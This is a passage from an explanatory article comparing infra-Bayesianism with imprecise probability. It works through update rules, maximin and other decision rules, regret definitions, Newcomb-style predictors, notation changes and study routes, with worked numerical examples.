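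$$(m, b) \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{Z}\Big(m|_A,\; b + \int_{A^c} g \, dm - h(0_A g)\Big).$$

Updating with this formula is dynamically consistent because, for a given *g*, it subtracts the same number from the value of every complete plan and divides by the same positive number, which preserves their order. When *h* is a single probability distribution, the numerator reduces to the expected payoff of *f* within *A* and the denominator to the probability of *A*. The formula is then Bayes' rule, and *g* cancels, so a Bayesian can safely ignore the other branches.

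The generalized Bayes rule also rescales each distribution by its own factor, whereas the infra-Bayesian update uses one factor for the whole set. In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, the distributions give "not yellow" probabilities from 7/12 to 3/4, and the generalized Bayes rule erases these differences.

They use the urn for two choices between betting on black and betting on red, each made after the announcement that the ball is not yellow. In one choice, a yellow ball would have paid nothing, while in the other it would have paid 1 whichever colour the agent had picked. The table shows what each bet is worth.

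| Payoff on yellow | Before the draw | After, by the generalized Bayes rule | After, by the infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | black 1/3, red 1/4 | black 4/9, red 3/7 | black 4/7, red 3/7 |
| 1 | black 7/12, red 2/3 | black 4/9, red 3/7 | black 4/9, red 5/9 |

The preferences before the draw follow Ellsberg's pattern. An agent that conditions every distribution in its set on the announcement cannot tell the two choices apart afterward, so it bets on black both times and reverses its plan for the second choice. The infra-Bayesian update preserves both preferences.

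The number *Z* takes the place of the probability of the evidence. When yellow pays 0, *Z* is 7/12, the lowest probability of "not yellow" in the set, and when yellow pays 1, it is 3/4, the highest. *Z* measures how much the agent's guarantee still depends on what happens within *A*. If *Z* is 0, nothing the agent does now changes its worst-case result, and the update is undefined, like Bayes' rule after an event of probability zero. An agent with a prior over several infradistributions multiplies each one's weight by its *Z*, so hypotheses with a *Z* of 0 get zero weight.

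### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

Kosoy credits a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule, and Pires explains that paper clearly. In Savage's theory of expected utility, if two bets pay the same outside *A*, an agent's preference between them does not depend on what that common payoff is. One can therefore define the agent's preference after learning *A* by giving both bets any common payoff *h* outside *A* and seeing which one the agent prefers before learning *A*. With sets of probabilities, the answer can depend on *h*, as it does in the urn example. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore defined a family of update rules, one for each choice of *h*.

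Gilboa and Schmeidler then asked which members of the family are well behaved. Wang (2003) summarises their theorem for agents that value payoffs by the Choquet integral. If the updated preferences must still have that form, *h* must be either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for the highest because it suits a pessimist. The agent behaves as if it would have received the best prize had *A* not happened, so the evidence disappoints it.

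For credal sets, they defined a maximum likelihood rule, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those on the evidence. They proved that the two approaches agree when a belief can be described both by a credal set and by the Choquet integral. In such cases the result is also the Dempster-Shafer rule, the standard way to update in Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. In the urn, the rule keeps the single distribution in which "not yellow" has probability 3/4, which makes black worth 4/9 and red 5/9. These match the infra-Bayesian values for the case where yellow pays 1, as they should, since 1 is the best prize.

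The infra-Bayesian update belongs to this family, with *h* set to whatever the agent's plan pays outside *A*, so Kosoy is right that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already defined it. But the rule they recommended would not have solved the founders' problem. In COPY and REVERSE HEADS, a best prize of 1 on tails adds 0.5 to the value of both answers in both environments, so "heads" and "tails" still tie, as they would with any fixed prize. The agent needs an *h* that pays 1 on tails in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, because its plan would have earned those payoffs. Hanany and Klibanoff count the maximum likelihood rule among those that make an agent reverse its plan. In their urn, the rule favours red in both choices, which is wrong when yellow pays nothing.

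### What the older field knows

Economists who study ambiguity discussed this difficulty at length before infra-Bayesianism existed. Hanany and Klibanoff require that, after the evidence arrives, the plan an agent chose beforehand still be at least as good as every available plan that pays the same outside *A*. They keep credal sets but condition only some of the distributions in them, selected according to the choice the agent faces. In the urn, any closed convex set of distributions that give black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7 meets this requirement when yellow pays nothing. When yellow pays 1, the range is 4/9 to 1/2.

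A single updated belief, with black at exactly one half, would work for both choices, so they add a third option that pays 19/36 on either black or red. The agent's best choices before the draw stay the same, but the permitted ranges for black shrink to 19/36–4/7 and 4/9–17/36. These ranges don't overlap, so no single updated set works for both choices. The infra-Bayesian update gives black 4/7 in one case and 4/9 in the other, which is inside the permitted range each time. In 2007 they claimed to have the first rules that combined Ellsberg's pattern with dynamic consistency for every event to which all the distributions give a positive probability.

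Other responses keep the usual update. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* starts from the fact that an agent that is not neutral about ambiguity must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes still possible should affect a choice. The experimenters sorted subjects who were not neutral into three established types. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, which earns it 0.625 in COPY and REVERSE HEADS. A naive agent makes the same plan and then abandons it, so it secures 0.5. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will mix evenly after heads and can also do no better than 0.5, but it would pay up to 0.125 beforehand for a way to bind itself to the plan. The experimenters rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of their subjects.

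One commenter questioned whether the inconsistency is a problem, asking Kosoy why the earlier self, who cares which answer the agent gives after heads, should be right and the later self, who is indifferent, wrong. She replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent to respect its own prior. Consistency matters if the earlier self can control what its later selves do, and it matters in learning theory because regret bounds evaluate an agent from the standpoint of its prior. She allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that has since done more computation and has reason to trust its present judgement more.

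Specialists in imprecise probability also criticise the generalized Bayes rule for a reason unrelated to plans. Cattaneo considers a coin that is either fair or loaded to land on one particular side three times in four. Two Bayesians each think the coin is equally likely to be fair or loaded, but the first thinks any loading favours heads and the second thinks it favours tails. After 77 heads in 100 tosses, the first gives heads on the next toss a probability of about 0.745, and the second gives it about 0.5. The first had given the result over four million times the probability that the second did, but the rule doesn't use this difference and returns the whole range from 0.5 to 0.745. Cattaneo would weight each probability distribution in the set by its past success, but admits that this lacks the usual justification of protecting the agent from a sure loss.

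Infra-Bayesianism does not remove this problem if the agent puts both Bayesians in one credal set. If the payoff in every other branch is 0, the updated lower expectation of heads on the next toss is 0.5, the bad predictor's value. If that payoff is 1, the lower expectation is 0.745. To learn reliably which Bayesian to trust, the agent has to treat them as separate hypotheses, each with its own prior weight. The evidence then moves almost all the weight to the better one. Somebody used to imprecise probability, where one large set often represents everything a person believes, might not think to split it up.

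Whether the usual update misleads a reader trained in imprecise probability depends on which part of the field they studied. Someone who learned the generalized Bayes rule as the way to price bets that are called off if the evidence does not occur, and went no further, will probably condition every distribution in an infra-Bayesian problem and get a wrong answer without noticing. Someone who has read Hanany and Klibanoff already knows that a consistent update has to depend on more than the evidence, and would see why an a-measure needs a constant. They would still find the formula new, but they would know what it is for, while many alignment researchers first meet the constant as an unexplained extra number.

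### How much of this a newcomer needs

The update formula does not tell an agent how to plan, because it takes *g* as given, and *g* depends on what the agent would do in every branch it did not reach. With one toss and two possible answers there are four plans, as in the table. With three tosses, where each answer may depend on all the tosses so far, there are 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, and with five there are about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Updating lets an agent that already has a plan replace all the other branches with one number for each a-measure. Finding a good plan is a separate problem, which learning theory addresses. This fits Kosoy's remark to Demski that learning algorithms matter more in practice than the update rule.

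An agent can also avoid updating by choosing its policy in advance, as Kosoy's earliest agents did. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* follows a similar order, covering policies, regret and learnability for ordinary Bayesian agents in its second part and generalising them in its third. A newcomer can learn much of this material knowing only that the generalized Bayes rule is unsafe for carrying out a plan. They can learn that from the COPY and REVERSE HEADS table alone, and somebody who can reproduce the 0.625 and the 0.5 has understood the difficulty.

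How soon a newcomer needs the formula depends on what they want to research. Kosoy told Demski she did not yet know which infradistributions the theory needs. Her results on learning suggested a class even narrower than credal sets. But physicalism, her account of agents that are part of the physical world they reason about, seemed to work better with the class in which the mass and constant of each relevant a-measure add up to 1. A newcomer drawn to physicalism therefore has reason to learn to work with constants early, while one who prefers bandits can put the formula off.

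## Which other habits and terms mean something different?

Someone who knows imprecise probability well can get the update rule right and still misread an infra-Bayesian text. The two literatures differ on whether a belief must determine every choice and on what makes a credal set correct. The terms "regret" and "belief function" also have different meanings in each.

### Indecision

Walley and Levi both let a rational agent be undecided. Walley's rule, maximality, permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected value, possibly tied, under at least one distribution in the set.

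A bet pays 10 if the event with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45 occurs. The agent may buy the bet at 4, sell it at 4, or abstain.

| Option | Expected value at 0.3 | At 0.4 | At 0.45 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sell | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No option beats another at every probability, so maximality permits all three. E-admissibility does too, because selling is best at 0.3, buying is best at 0.45, and all three tie at 0.4. It permits abstaining only because of that tie. If the agent could buy at 3.9 or sell at 4.1, either trade would be worth 0.1 at a probability of 0.4, and abstaining would not be best at any probability. E-admissibility would then exclude abstaining, but maximality would still permit it unless the agent could flip a coin to choose between the two trades, which is worth 0.1 at every probability.

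An agent that follows the maximin rule abstains at the original prices. An infradistribution assigns a number to every payoff, so the agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Walley's theory also allows what Miranda calls indeterminacy, where the agent has no preference between two options but does not regard them as equivalent.

A small reward can distinguish indeterminacy from indifference. Suppose the agent receives 0.1 for abstaining. Maximality still permits buying, because buying is worth 0.5 at a probability of 0.45. Without the reward, a maximin agent is indifferent between abstaining and a coin flip between buying and selling, because it values both at 0. The extra 0.1 makes it prefer abstaining.

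An agent that makes its decisions one at a time can lose money through indecision. Suppose it can buy the bet at 4.2 and later sell it at 3.8. Maximality permits buying, because the bet is worth 4.5 at the top of the interval. It then permits selling, because the bet is worth only 3 at the bottom. An agent that does both loses 0.4 whatever happens. A defender of maximality can answer that the agent should compare whole plans, since abstaining beats buying and then selling under every distribution.

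Infra-Bayesian agents compare whole plans anyway, but regret bounds also need a value for the learner's plan and a value for the best plan, and maximality gives neither. A reader used to indecision can therefore accept the maximin rule in order to get regret bounds, without agreeing that every rational agent must follow it. Readers who come from the economics of ambiguity will probably not find this odd, because Pires's work and Hanany and Klibanoff's work already assume agents that use the rule.

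### Other rules for choosing

The second post of the 2020 sequence defines the expected value of a payoff as its lowest value over a set. A commenter noticed that this definition leads to the maximin rule and suggested also studying versions based on Hurwicz's rule or Savage's minimax regret.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. It was meant for situations with no probabilities at all, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) explains, but one can apply it to the highest and lowest expected values over a credal set. With a weight of α on the best case, the three options score

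$$\text{buy: } 1.5\alpha - 1, \qquad \text{sell: } 1.5\alpha - 0.5, \qquad \text{abstain: } 0.$$

The agent abstains if α is below one third and sells if it is above. It never buys, however optimistic it is.

Minimax regret gives yet another answer, which is to sell with probability 1/3 and otherwise abstain. This lowers the largest regret to 2/3, compared with 2 for always buying and 1 for always selling or always abstaining. When the same agent could only buy or refuse, it bought with probability 1/3. Adding the option to sell therefore made it stop buying, because under this rule the evaluation of an option depends on which others are available. Under the maximin rule, each option's value stays the same whatever the alternatives are.

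Another reader asked whether any rule other than the worst case would break the "Nirvana trick", which Diffractor and Vanessa use to handle predictors. For Newcomb's problem, the agent considers two environments. In one, the predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only the closed box, and in the other that it will take both. An agent that acts against the prediction receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana.

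| Choice | If the predictor foresaw one box | If the predictor foresaw two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst case is always the environment where the prediction is correct, so a maximin agent takes one box. Hurwicz's rule makes both choices infinitely good if it gives the best case any weight, and maximality permits both choices. Anyone who replaces the maximin rule therefore also has to replace the treatment of predictors.

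Someone replied to that reader that taking the worst case "is what infradistributions do", and that some other rules reduce to it. Minimax regret, for example, reduces to it if we subtract from each payoff the amount that the best option in that environment would have earned. In the betting example, we subtract 1 at a probability of 0.3 and 0.5 at 0.45. Buying then has a worst case of −2, and selling and abstaining have −1 each, which are the largest regrets with a minus sign. A reader who prefers minimax regret can thus keep the mathematics and change the payoffs, though the amounts subtracted have to change whenever the options do.

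### Prices and hypotheses

In Walley's theory, a lower expectation is a price, which Miranda defines as the supremum of what a person would pay for an uncertain reward. The person would buy at any lower price but has not committed either way at the supremum itself. The upper expectation is the infimum of the prices at which they would sell the reward. These prices describe what the person is disposed to do, and the theory includes tests of whether they are consistent with one another.

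If Miranda's game show contestant offered 5,000 euros for the green prize and 5,500 for the black one, the contestant would pay 10,500 euros for two prizes that together pay 10,000 on a green or red ball and 9,000 on a black one. The contestant would lose money on every draw, so we can tell that the prices are irrational without knowing what the urn contains. Whether the prices fit the evidence is a separate matter, and Miranda treats coherence as only the minimum that rationality requires.

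In infra-Bayesianism, a credal set is a hypothesis, which can be true or false. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, a later part of Gelb's sequence, gives the example of a conservation group that looks after a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year the group either manages the population or does nothing. If it does nothing, the chance of local extinction depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure. The group estimates this chance as 0.2 if connectivity is 25 percent and 0.08 if it is 50 percent, so its credal set contains every probability from 0.08 to 0.2. The hypothesis is true if nature always draws the outcome from some distribution in the set.

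If this belief is read as a pair of prices, the group would pay up to 8 for a bet that pays 100 on extinction, and would sell the bet for anything above 20. If connectivity then collapses and the probability of extinction rises to 0.3, the prices are still coherent, but the hypothesis is now false, and its guarantee of at least an 80 percent chance of survival for the year no longer holds.

The two readings also treat a wider set differently. Read as prices, an interval from 0.05 to 0.4 describes somebody who trades less often than somebody with a narrower interval. Read as a hypothesis, the wider interval is more likely to be true but guarantees only a 60 percent chance of survival, a trade-off that the price reading does not show.

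*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* allows nature to pick a different distribution from the set every year, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A reader may instead imagine one fixed, unknown probability. In that case, if the group does nothing, the chance that the tigers die out in exactly the second year is between 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If nature chooses afresh each year, the chance is between 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.184. Imprecise probability has several notions of independence, as Miranda notes, so a reader trained in it should know to ask which one applies.

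With general infradistributions, a payoff's value can differ from the price an agent would pay for it. In an example from a reply to one reader, a belief about a coin consists of two a-measures, both with constant 0. One has a mass of 3 on tails and the other has a mass of 1 on heads, so a payoff is worth either three times what it pays on tails or exactly what it pays on heads, whichever is smaller. A ticket that pays 0.5 on heads and nothing on tails is worth 0 by itself.

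If the agent already has a sure 0.5 and buys the ticket for 0.25, it ends up with 0.75 on heads and 0.25 on tails, which it values at 0.75. It would pay as much as one third for a ticket that it values at 0 on its own. This cannot happen with a credal set, because adding a constant to a gamble raises its value by exactly that constant. The price interpretation depends on that property, which general infradistributions lack.

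The reader still asked whether some aspect of reality should determine the set of a-measures, since the example seemed to choose a set that would rationalise the agent's behaviour. The reply was that a credal set guarantees a certain expected utility only if it contains the true distribution, whereas a general infradistribution gives a guarantee that varies with the true distribution. Someone who thinks of beliefs as dispositions to bet might not have objected. Reading a credal set as a list of prices probably obscures Kosoy's reason for wanting credal sets more than any other habit in this section does, because her argument about nonrealizability is about hypotheses that are true but incomplete.

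### Regret and priors

The word "prior" can mislead. In the older literature on imprecise probability, an imprecise prior is usually a set of distributions over precise hypotheses, and a textbook account of learning updates a single credal set. An infra-Bayesian prior is usually one distribution over many imprecise hypotheses, each of which is a credal set.

A commenter on the part of Gelb's sequence about credal sets found this arrangement strange. It seemed to have three levels, with probabilities over credal sets whose members are probability distributions, and the commenter wondered why anyone would average over the sets but assume the worst within each. The reply was that ordinary reinforcement learning also uses both average and worst-case regret, and that the papers on infra-Bayesianism concentrate on bounds that hold for every hypothesis, with no prior. One could also replace the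 prior with a set of priors, which would cover both cases.

The commenter then asked what could justify probabilities over hypotheses when the truth is outside all of them. The reply was that the truth is probably inside some of the sets, even though no hypothesis describes it exactly. One could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute with, and replace each hypothesis with a manageable credal set that contains it, keeping the hypothesis's weight.

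Another reader had expected credal sets to enter the definition of regret in a different way, and proposed an alternative. The reply was that the proposal did not deal with nonrealizability at all. Two definitions are easy to confuse here. Savage's rule looks at an option's largest regret over the credal set. For an option *a* and a single hypothesis *K*, infra-Bayesian regret is instead

$$\max_b \underline{E}_K[b] - \underline{E}_K[a].$$

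Savage's regret compares the agent with somebody who knows the true distribution, whereas infra-Bayesian regret compares it with somebody who knows only the credal set. The infra-Bayesian definition also subtracts one worst case from another.

| Option | Savage's regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2 | 1 |
| Sell | 1 | 0.5 |
| Abstain | 1 | 0 |

The difference between the two definitions of regret determines whether an agent can learn. In Kosoy's example, an agent that guesses *T* of the odd bits by flipping a coin expects to get half right. Someone who knew the sequence would get them all right, so Savage's regret is *T*/2, and no method of guessing does better in the worst case. This regret grows in proportion to *T* however long the agent learns. The infra-Bayesian regret on those bits is 0, because half is the best anyone could guarantee from the hypothesis alone.

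A reader who knows Savage's rule will overestimate what an infra-Bayesian theorem about "regret" guarantees. The mistake is hard to notice because both definitions give plausible numbers.

### Two kinds of belief function

In Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence, a belief function is a special kind of lower probability. It is defined by weights that add up to one and are assigned to sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes. The belief in an event is the total weight of the sets that lie wholly inside it. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, red has a weight of one third and the pair blue-or-yellow has a weight of two thirds. The belief in blue is then 0 and the belief in blue-or-yellow is two thirds. These are also the lower expectations of bets on those events. Miranda lists belief functions among the special cases of coherent lower previsions.

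In the 2020 sequence, a belief function takes a policy and returns a set of probability distributions over histories, or more generally a set of measures with constants. Diffractor and Vanessa introduced it because a set of environments can contain redundant information. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions and then sees a 0 or a 1. In one environment it always sees 0, and in another it always sees 1. Adding a third environment, in which it sees 0 after one action and 1 after the other, does not change the belief function, because both 0 and 1 were already possible whichever action the agent took.

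The two uses have almost nothing in common, since the older belief function takes an event and returns a number, while the infra-Bayesian one takes a policy and returns a set. A specialist would probably take the title of the third post in the 2020 sequence, *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, to mean work on choosing with Dempster-Shafer beliefs. The first definition should clear up the confusion, but the shared term may still lead to misleading search results. Gelb's sequence avoids the problem by calling the infra-Bayesian function a law.

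### Losses, rewards and obsolete notation

The 2020 sequence gives the agent rewards between 0 and 1 and takes the lowest value over a set, while much of the newer work gives it losses and takes the highest value. A footnote in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* explains that "infra" goes with an infimum over rewards and "supra" with a supremum over losses.

| Work | What the agent receives | Value over the set | Basic object |
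|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 sequence | rewards | lowest | infradistribution |
| *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* | losses | highest | credal set |
| *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, also in Gelb's sequence | losses | highest | supracontribution |
| *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* | rewards | lowest | infradistribution |

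The last of these dates from 2026, so not everyone has switched to losses. The agent makes the same choices either way. The payoffs in the betting example lie between −6 and 6, so subtracting each from 6 and dividing by 12 turns them into losses from 0 to 1. The highest expected loss is then 0.583 for buying, 0.542 for selling and 0.5 for abstaining, so the agent again abstains. But a reader who associates the maximum over a credal set with Walley's upper prevision, the selling price, may mistake a very cautious agent for an optimistic one.

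*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* goes beyond credal sets by using contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that includes zero and, for every contribution in it, all smaller ones. The missing mass is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as the agent doing something that a perfect predictor did not foresee. Contradictions have zero loss, and the value is the highest loss over the set, so they determine the value only if every alternative also has zero loss. This serves the same purpose as Nirvana without infinite rewards.

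A commenter who works on semimeasures pointed out that missing probability means the opposite in their research. Take the earlier semimeasure, with 0.5 on the bit 0 and 0.3 on the bit 1, and let the loss be 0.2 for a 0 and 1 for a 1. Treated as a contribution, it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, because the missing 0.2 of probability adds no loss. The worst distribution in its core puts that missing probability on the bit 1, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The second reading is standard in imprecise probability, so this trap does concern that field.

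The same commenter noticed a resemblance to Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013). Halpern and Leung attach a weight to each distribution in the set because an agent that updates each distribution separately does not always learn properly. A contribution is in effect a distribution whose weight is the contribution's total mass. The commenter asked whether minimising regret over a weighted set was the same as minimising loss over a supracontribution.

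The reply was that it is not, because Halpern and Leung generalise minimax regret, while infra-Bayesianism generalises the maximin rule. The betting example shows the difference if the distribution at 0.3 has weight 1 and the one at 0.45 has weight 0.95.

| Option | Highest weighted regret | Highest weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2 | 0.583 |
| Sell | 0.95 | 0.515 |
| Abstain | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that follows Halpern and Leung sells, while an infra-Bayesian agent abstains. According to the reply, minimax regret also does not combine well with learning. The closest existing approach is adversarial bandits, in which the learner is judged against the best fixed choice in hindsight. This approach becomes statistically intractable when the world has states that carry over between rounds. Even without states, it implicitly assumes that the environment would have behaved the same way if the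 learner had chosen differently.

Some confusion comes from infra-Bayesianism's own changing notation and terms, not from imprecise probability. The founders call the 2020 notation obsolete. A crisp infradistribution in the 2020 posts is a credal set in Gelb's sequence, and supracontributions were once called ultracontributions. Within her sequence, Gelb calls the map from a state and an action to a set of distributions an "infrakernel" in one part, and calls its generalisation a "suprakernel" in the next.

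The 2020 posts also use sa-measures, which are a-measures that may have negative mass on some outcomes, as long as the constant is large enough to make up for it. For example, a mass of −0.2 on heads and 0.1 on tails with a constant of 0.2 is an sa-measure, because no payoff between 0 and 1 has a negative value under it. Adding it to an a-measure therefore never lowers the value of any payoff. The founders add every such sum to the set, so that two sets that give every payoff the same value become the same set.

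A reader asked why the founders did not use a-measures from the start. Appel answered that sa-measures made the theorems cleaner, but that the founders had changed their minds about three times over how to enlarge the sets. Someone who gets stuck here has not missed anything in Walley. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* leaves out the negative masses that sa-measures allow.

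## Is it quicker to study imprecise probability first or to start with infra-Bayesianism?

Starting with infra-Bayesianism is probably quicker for a newcomer who wants to understand the theory, because the introduction its founders now recommend defines credal sets in about a thousand words. Nobody has timed the two routes against each other, so a comparison has to start from the length of the reading and some assumptions about speed. Suppose that:

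- a learner reads two to five pages of mathematics an hour, where a page is 3,000 characters;
- a chapter of an advanced textbook takes 15 to 30 hours, including exercises;
- every hour of lectures needs an hour of private study.

These estimates are guesses, and someone with a strong background might need half the time. The published figures are no more reliable. The forum's index lists reading times of 29 and 39 minutes for two of the main technical posts in the 2020 sequence, and two minutes for the proofs behind the last part of Gelb's sequence. Parker and Garrod each spent about 200 hours learning the theory through Appel's exercises.

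### A full course in the older field

Walley's 1991 book is the natural choice for a full course in imprecise probability, but it is out of print, according to the Society for Imprecise Probabilities' *Documentation*. A newcomer today would more likely use *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), which the society's members wrote and edited as a more accessible overview.

Walley's book has nine chapters, which at 15 to 30 hours each would take 135 to 270 hours. Miranda outlines their contents. Chapters 2 and 3 cover lower previsions, natural extension and the correspondence between prices and sets of distributions. These two chapters contain most of what carries over to infra-Bayesianism and would take 30 to 60 hours. Chapters 6 to 8 cover conditional lower previsions, so a third of the book develops a theory of updating that infra-Bayesianism replaces. The remaining chapters cover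 reasoning and behaviour, how to elicit probabilities from people, where imprecision comes from, and independence.

SIPTA also runs a week-long summer school every even year. The timetable for the 2024 school in Ghent lists 22 hours of lectures, five hours of group research and a one-hour panel discussion. An equal amount of private study would bring the total to 56 hours. An infra-Bayesian would make most use of the six lecture hours of general introduction and the three on decisions, which come to 18 hours with private study. The other lectures covered logic, graphical models in AI, random processes and quantum probability.

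The six-hour introduction assumed that students already understood probability with several variables. According to SIPTA, it aimed to give them a working knowledge of three ways to represent a belief (credal sets, lower and upper expectations, and sets of bets a person would accept), simple decisions, and how conditioning and independence change. A student who met those aims would know more about credal sets than Gelb's sequence requires.

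The latest SIPTA summer school was in Munich in July 2026, and if the pattern holds, the next one will be in 2028. Somebody starting now would have to work from the lecture materials, which the organisers have put online, according to LMU Munich's *2026 Summer School on Imprecise Probabilities in Munich* (2026).

Some of that material would help an infra-Bayesian directly. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, shows that a set of independent distributions need not be a credal set. In his example, one variable is 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and another is negative with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. If the variables are independent, the chance of both results is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 when both probabilities are at their lowest, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 when both are at their highest. An equal mixture of these two distributions gives both results a chance of 0.2,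 but gives the separate results chances of 0.5 and 0.375, whose product is 0.1875, so the variables are no longer independent. A maximin agent can add such mixtures to its set without changing any worst case, but a reader who expects every member of a credal set to keep the variables independent will misread the set.

Other parts would take a newcomer in the wrong direction. Quaeghebeur's robust Bayesian approach updates every prior in the set by Bayes's rule, which is the generalized Bayes rule again. He also teaches a method for predicting the next ball from an urn, which adds a few imaginary balls of unknown colour to those already seen. If *n* balls include *k* of the colours in question, and *s* is the number of imaginary balls, the probability that the next ball has one of those colours lies between

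$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

In his example, the balls so far are red, green, red, white and white, and *s* is 2. The probability of black or white is then between 2/7 and 4/7.

This method learns from data and never commits to one distribution, but it doesn't solve nonrealizability. Gelb's coin, for example, lands in alternating blocks of heads and tails, each twice as long as the last. After 21 heads in 31 flips, the method gives heads a probability between 21/33 and 23/33, or about 0.64 to 0.70, just before 32 tails in a row. Laplace's rule gave two thirds, so the interval is hardly an improvement, and it gets narrower as more flips come in. The method can't learn the coin's pattern because it assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter.

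### A short dose

A newcomer could instead read one introduction, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on imprecise probability. It covers the theory and the reasons for it before the philosophical problems, and puts the history in an appendix. Somebody who wanted only the definitions and the urn examples could stop before the philosophical problems, and reading that far might take two to four hours.

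Miranda's survey is more mathematical. It is about 42 pages long, so it would take 8 to 21 hours. He calls it a gentle introduction and sends readers to Walley for the full justification. The section on lower previsions without evidence contains most of what an infra-Bayesian needs. The later sections cover updating, independence, other theories and applications.

For practice, SIPTA's page lists a better source than either text: an introduction from its 2020 school with slides, two videos, exercises and solutions, all free. It also lists a 2022 lecture on Markov decision processes with imprecise probabilities, which may well be closer to infra-Bayesianism than anything in the introductory courses. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent whose actions move the world from one state to another, and Gelb covers a version with credal sets in her fourth part.

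### Gelb's sequence as a course

Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* over their own posts. Gelb published it in five parts between May and December 2025, with a separate section of proofs for each part after the first.

| Part | What it covers | Imprecise probability in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why Bayesian agents fail in worlds that match none of their hypotheses | One informal credal set, in the story of Bob and Ingrid |
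| 2 | Ordinary reinforcement learning theory | None |
| 3 | Credal sets, the worst-case rule, regret and learnability | Defined from the beginning |
| 4 | Decision processes in which credal sets describe how the world changes | Used throughout |
| 5 | Contributions, and Newcomb's problem and its relatives | Generalised beyond credal sets |

Gelb devotes all of the second part, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), to agents with ordinary probabilities. Her first example is a bird choosing between three levers, each of which delivers seeds with a fixed probability unknown to the bird. The bird has to try the levers to find the best one, but it gets fewer seeds on average when it tries a worse one. She then defines policies, losses, optimal policies and regret.

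She weights losses so that an agent that always loses 1 has a total loss of 1:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ell_t.$$

Here *ℓ*<sub>t</sub> is the loss at step *t*, and *γ* is a number below 1 that is larger for more patient agents. An agent learns a class of environments if its regret in each one goes to zero as *γ* approaches 1. The definition uses this limit because a patient agent has time to explore.

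Gelb's example of a failure, adapted from Hutter and also raised by Matolcsi, is an irreversible first move in one of two directions. The good direction in one possible world is the bad direction in the other. Suppose the agent gives the worlds probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the wrong move brings a loss of 1 at every later step. The best policy then has an average regret of 0.4, however patient the agent is. Gelb calls the state after the wrong move a trap. Readers need this vocabulary to follow infra-Bayesian theorems about learning, but neither regret nor learnability was a lecture topic at the 2024 school.

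The third part is the first to define credal sets properly. Gelb starts with two outcomes and shows that the probabilities from 0 to 1/4 form a credal set, as do those from 3/4 to 1, but the union of the two does not. A credal set must contain every mixture of its members, which the reader who asked Demski about beta distributions had missed.

She then introduces functions that return credal sets. In her example, the input is a person and the output is a credal set over how many cats that person has. William certainly has two, Carl certainly does not have two, and nothing is known about Amalie, so her credal set contains every distribution over the possible numbers. The laws used as infra-Bayesian hypotheses work the same way, with a policy as the input. A reader who has never heard of imprecise probability can follow this.

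The topology is harder. To prove that a best policy exists, Gelb has to show that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the credal set, which requires a distance between sets. She uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. The distance between the intervals from 0.3 to 0.45 and from 0.35 to 0.6 is 0.15, because 0.6 is 0.15 from the nearest point of the first interval and no point of the first is more than 0.05 from the second.

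The same idea needs more mathematics when there are infinitely many possible futures. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* uses weak topologies and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, a distance between probability distributions that takes account of how far apart their outcomes are. Attending a summer school on imprecise probability first would not make these pages easier to follow.

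In the fourth part, Gelb shows how an agent can ignore details of the world and still have a guarantee. The agent merges many detailed states into a few coarse ones and uses a credal set to cover what it no longer tracks. She also connects these processes with two-player games and gives an algorithm for finding a good policy. The fifth part applies the theory to several versions of Newcomb's problem that the agent meets repeatedly, and states a theorem on when the best policy in the model is also best for the original problem.

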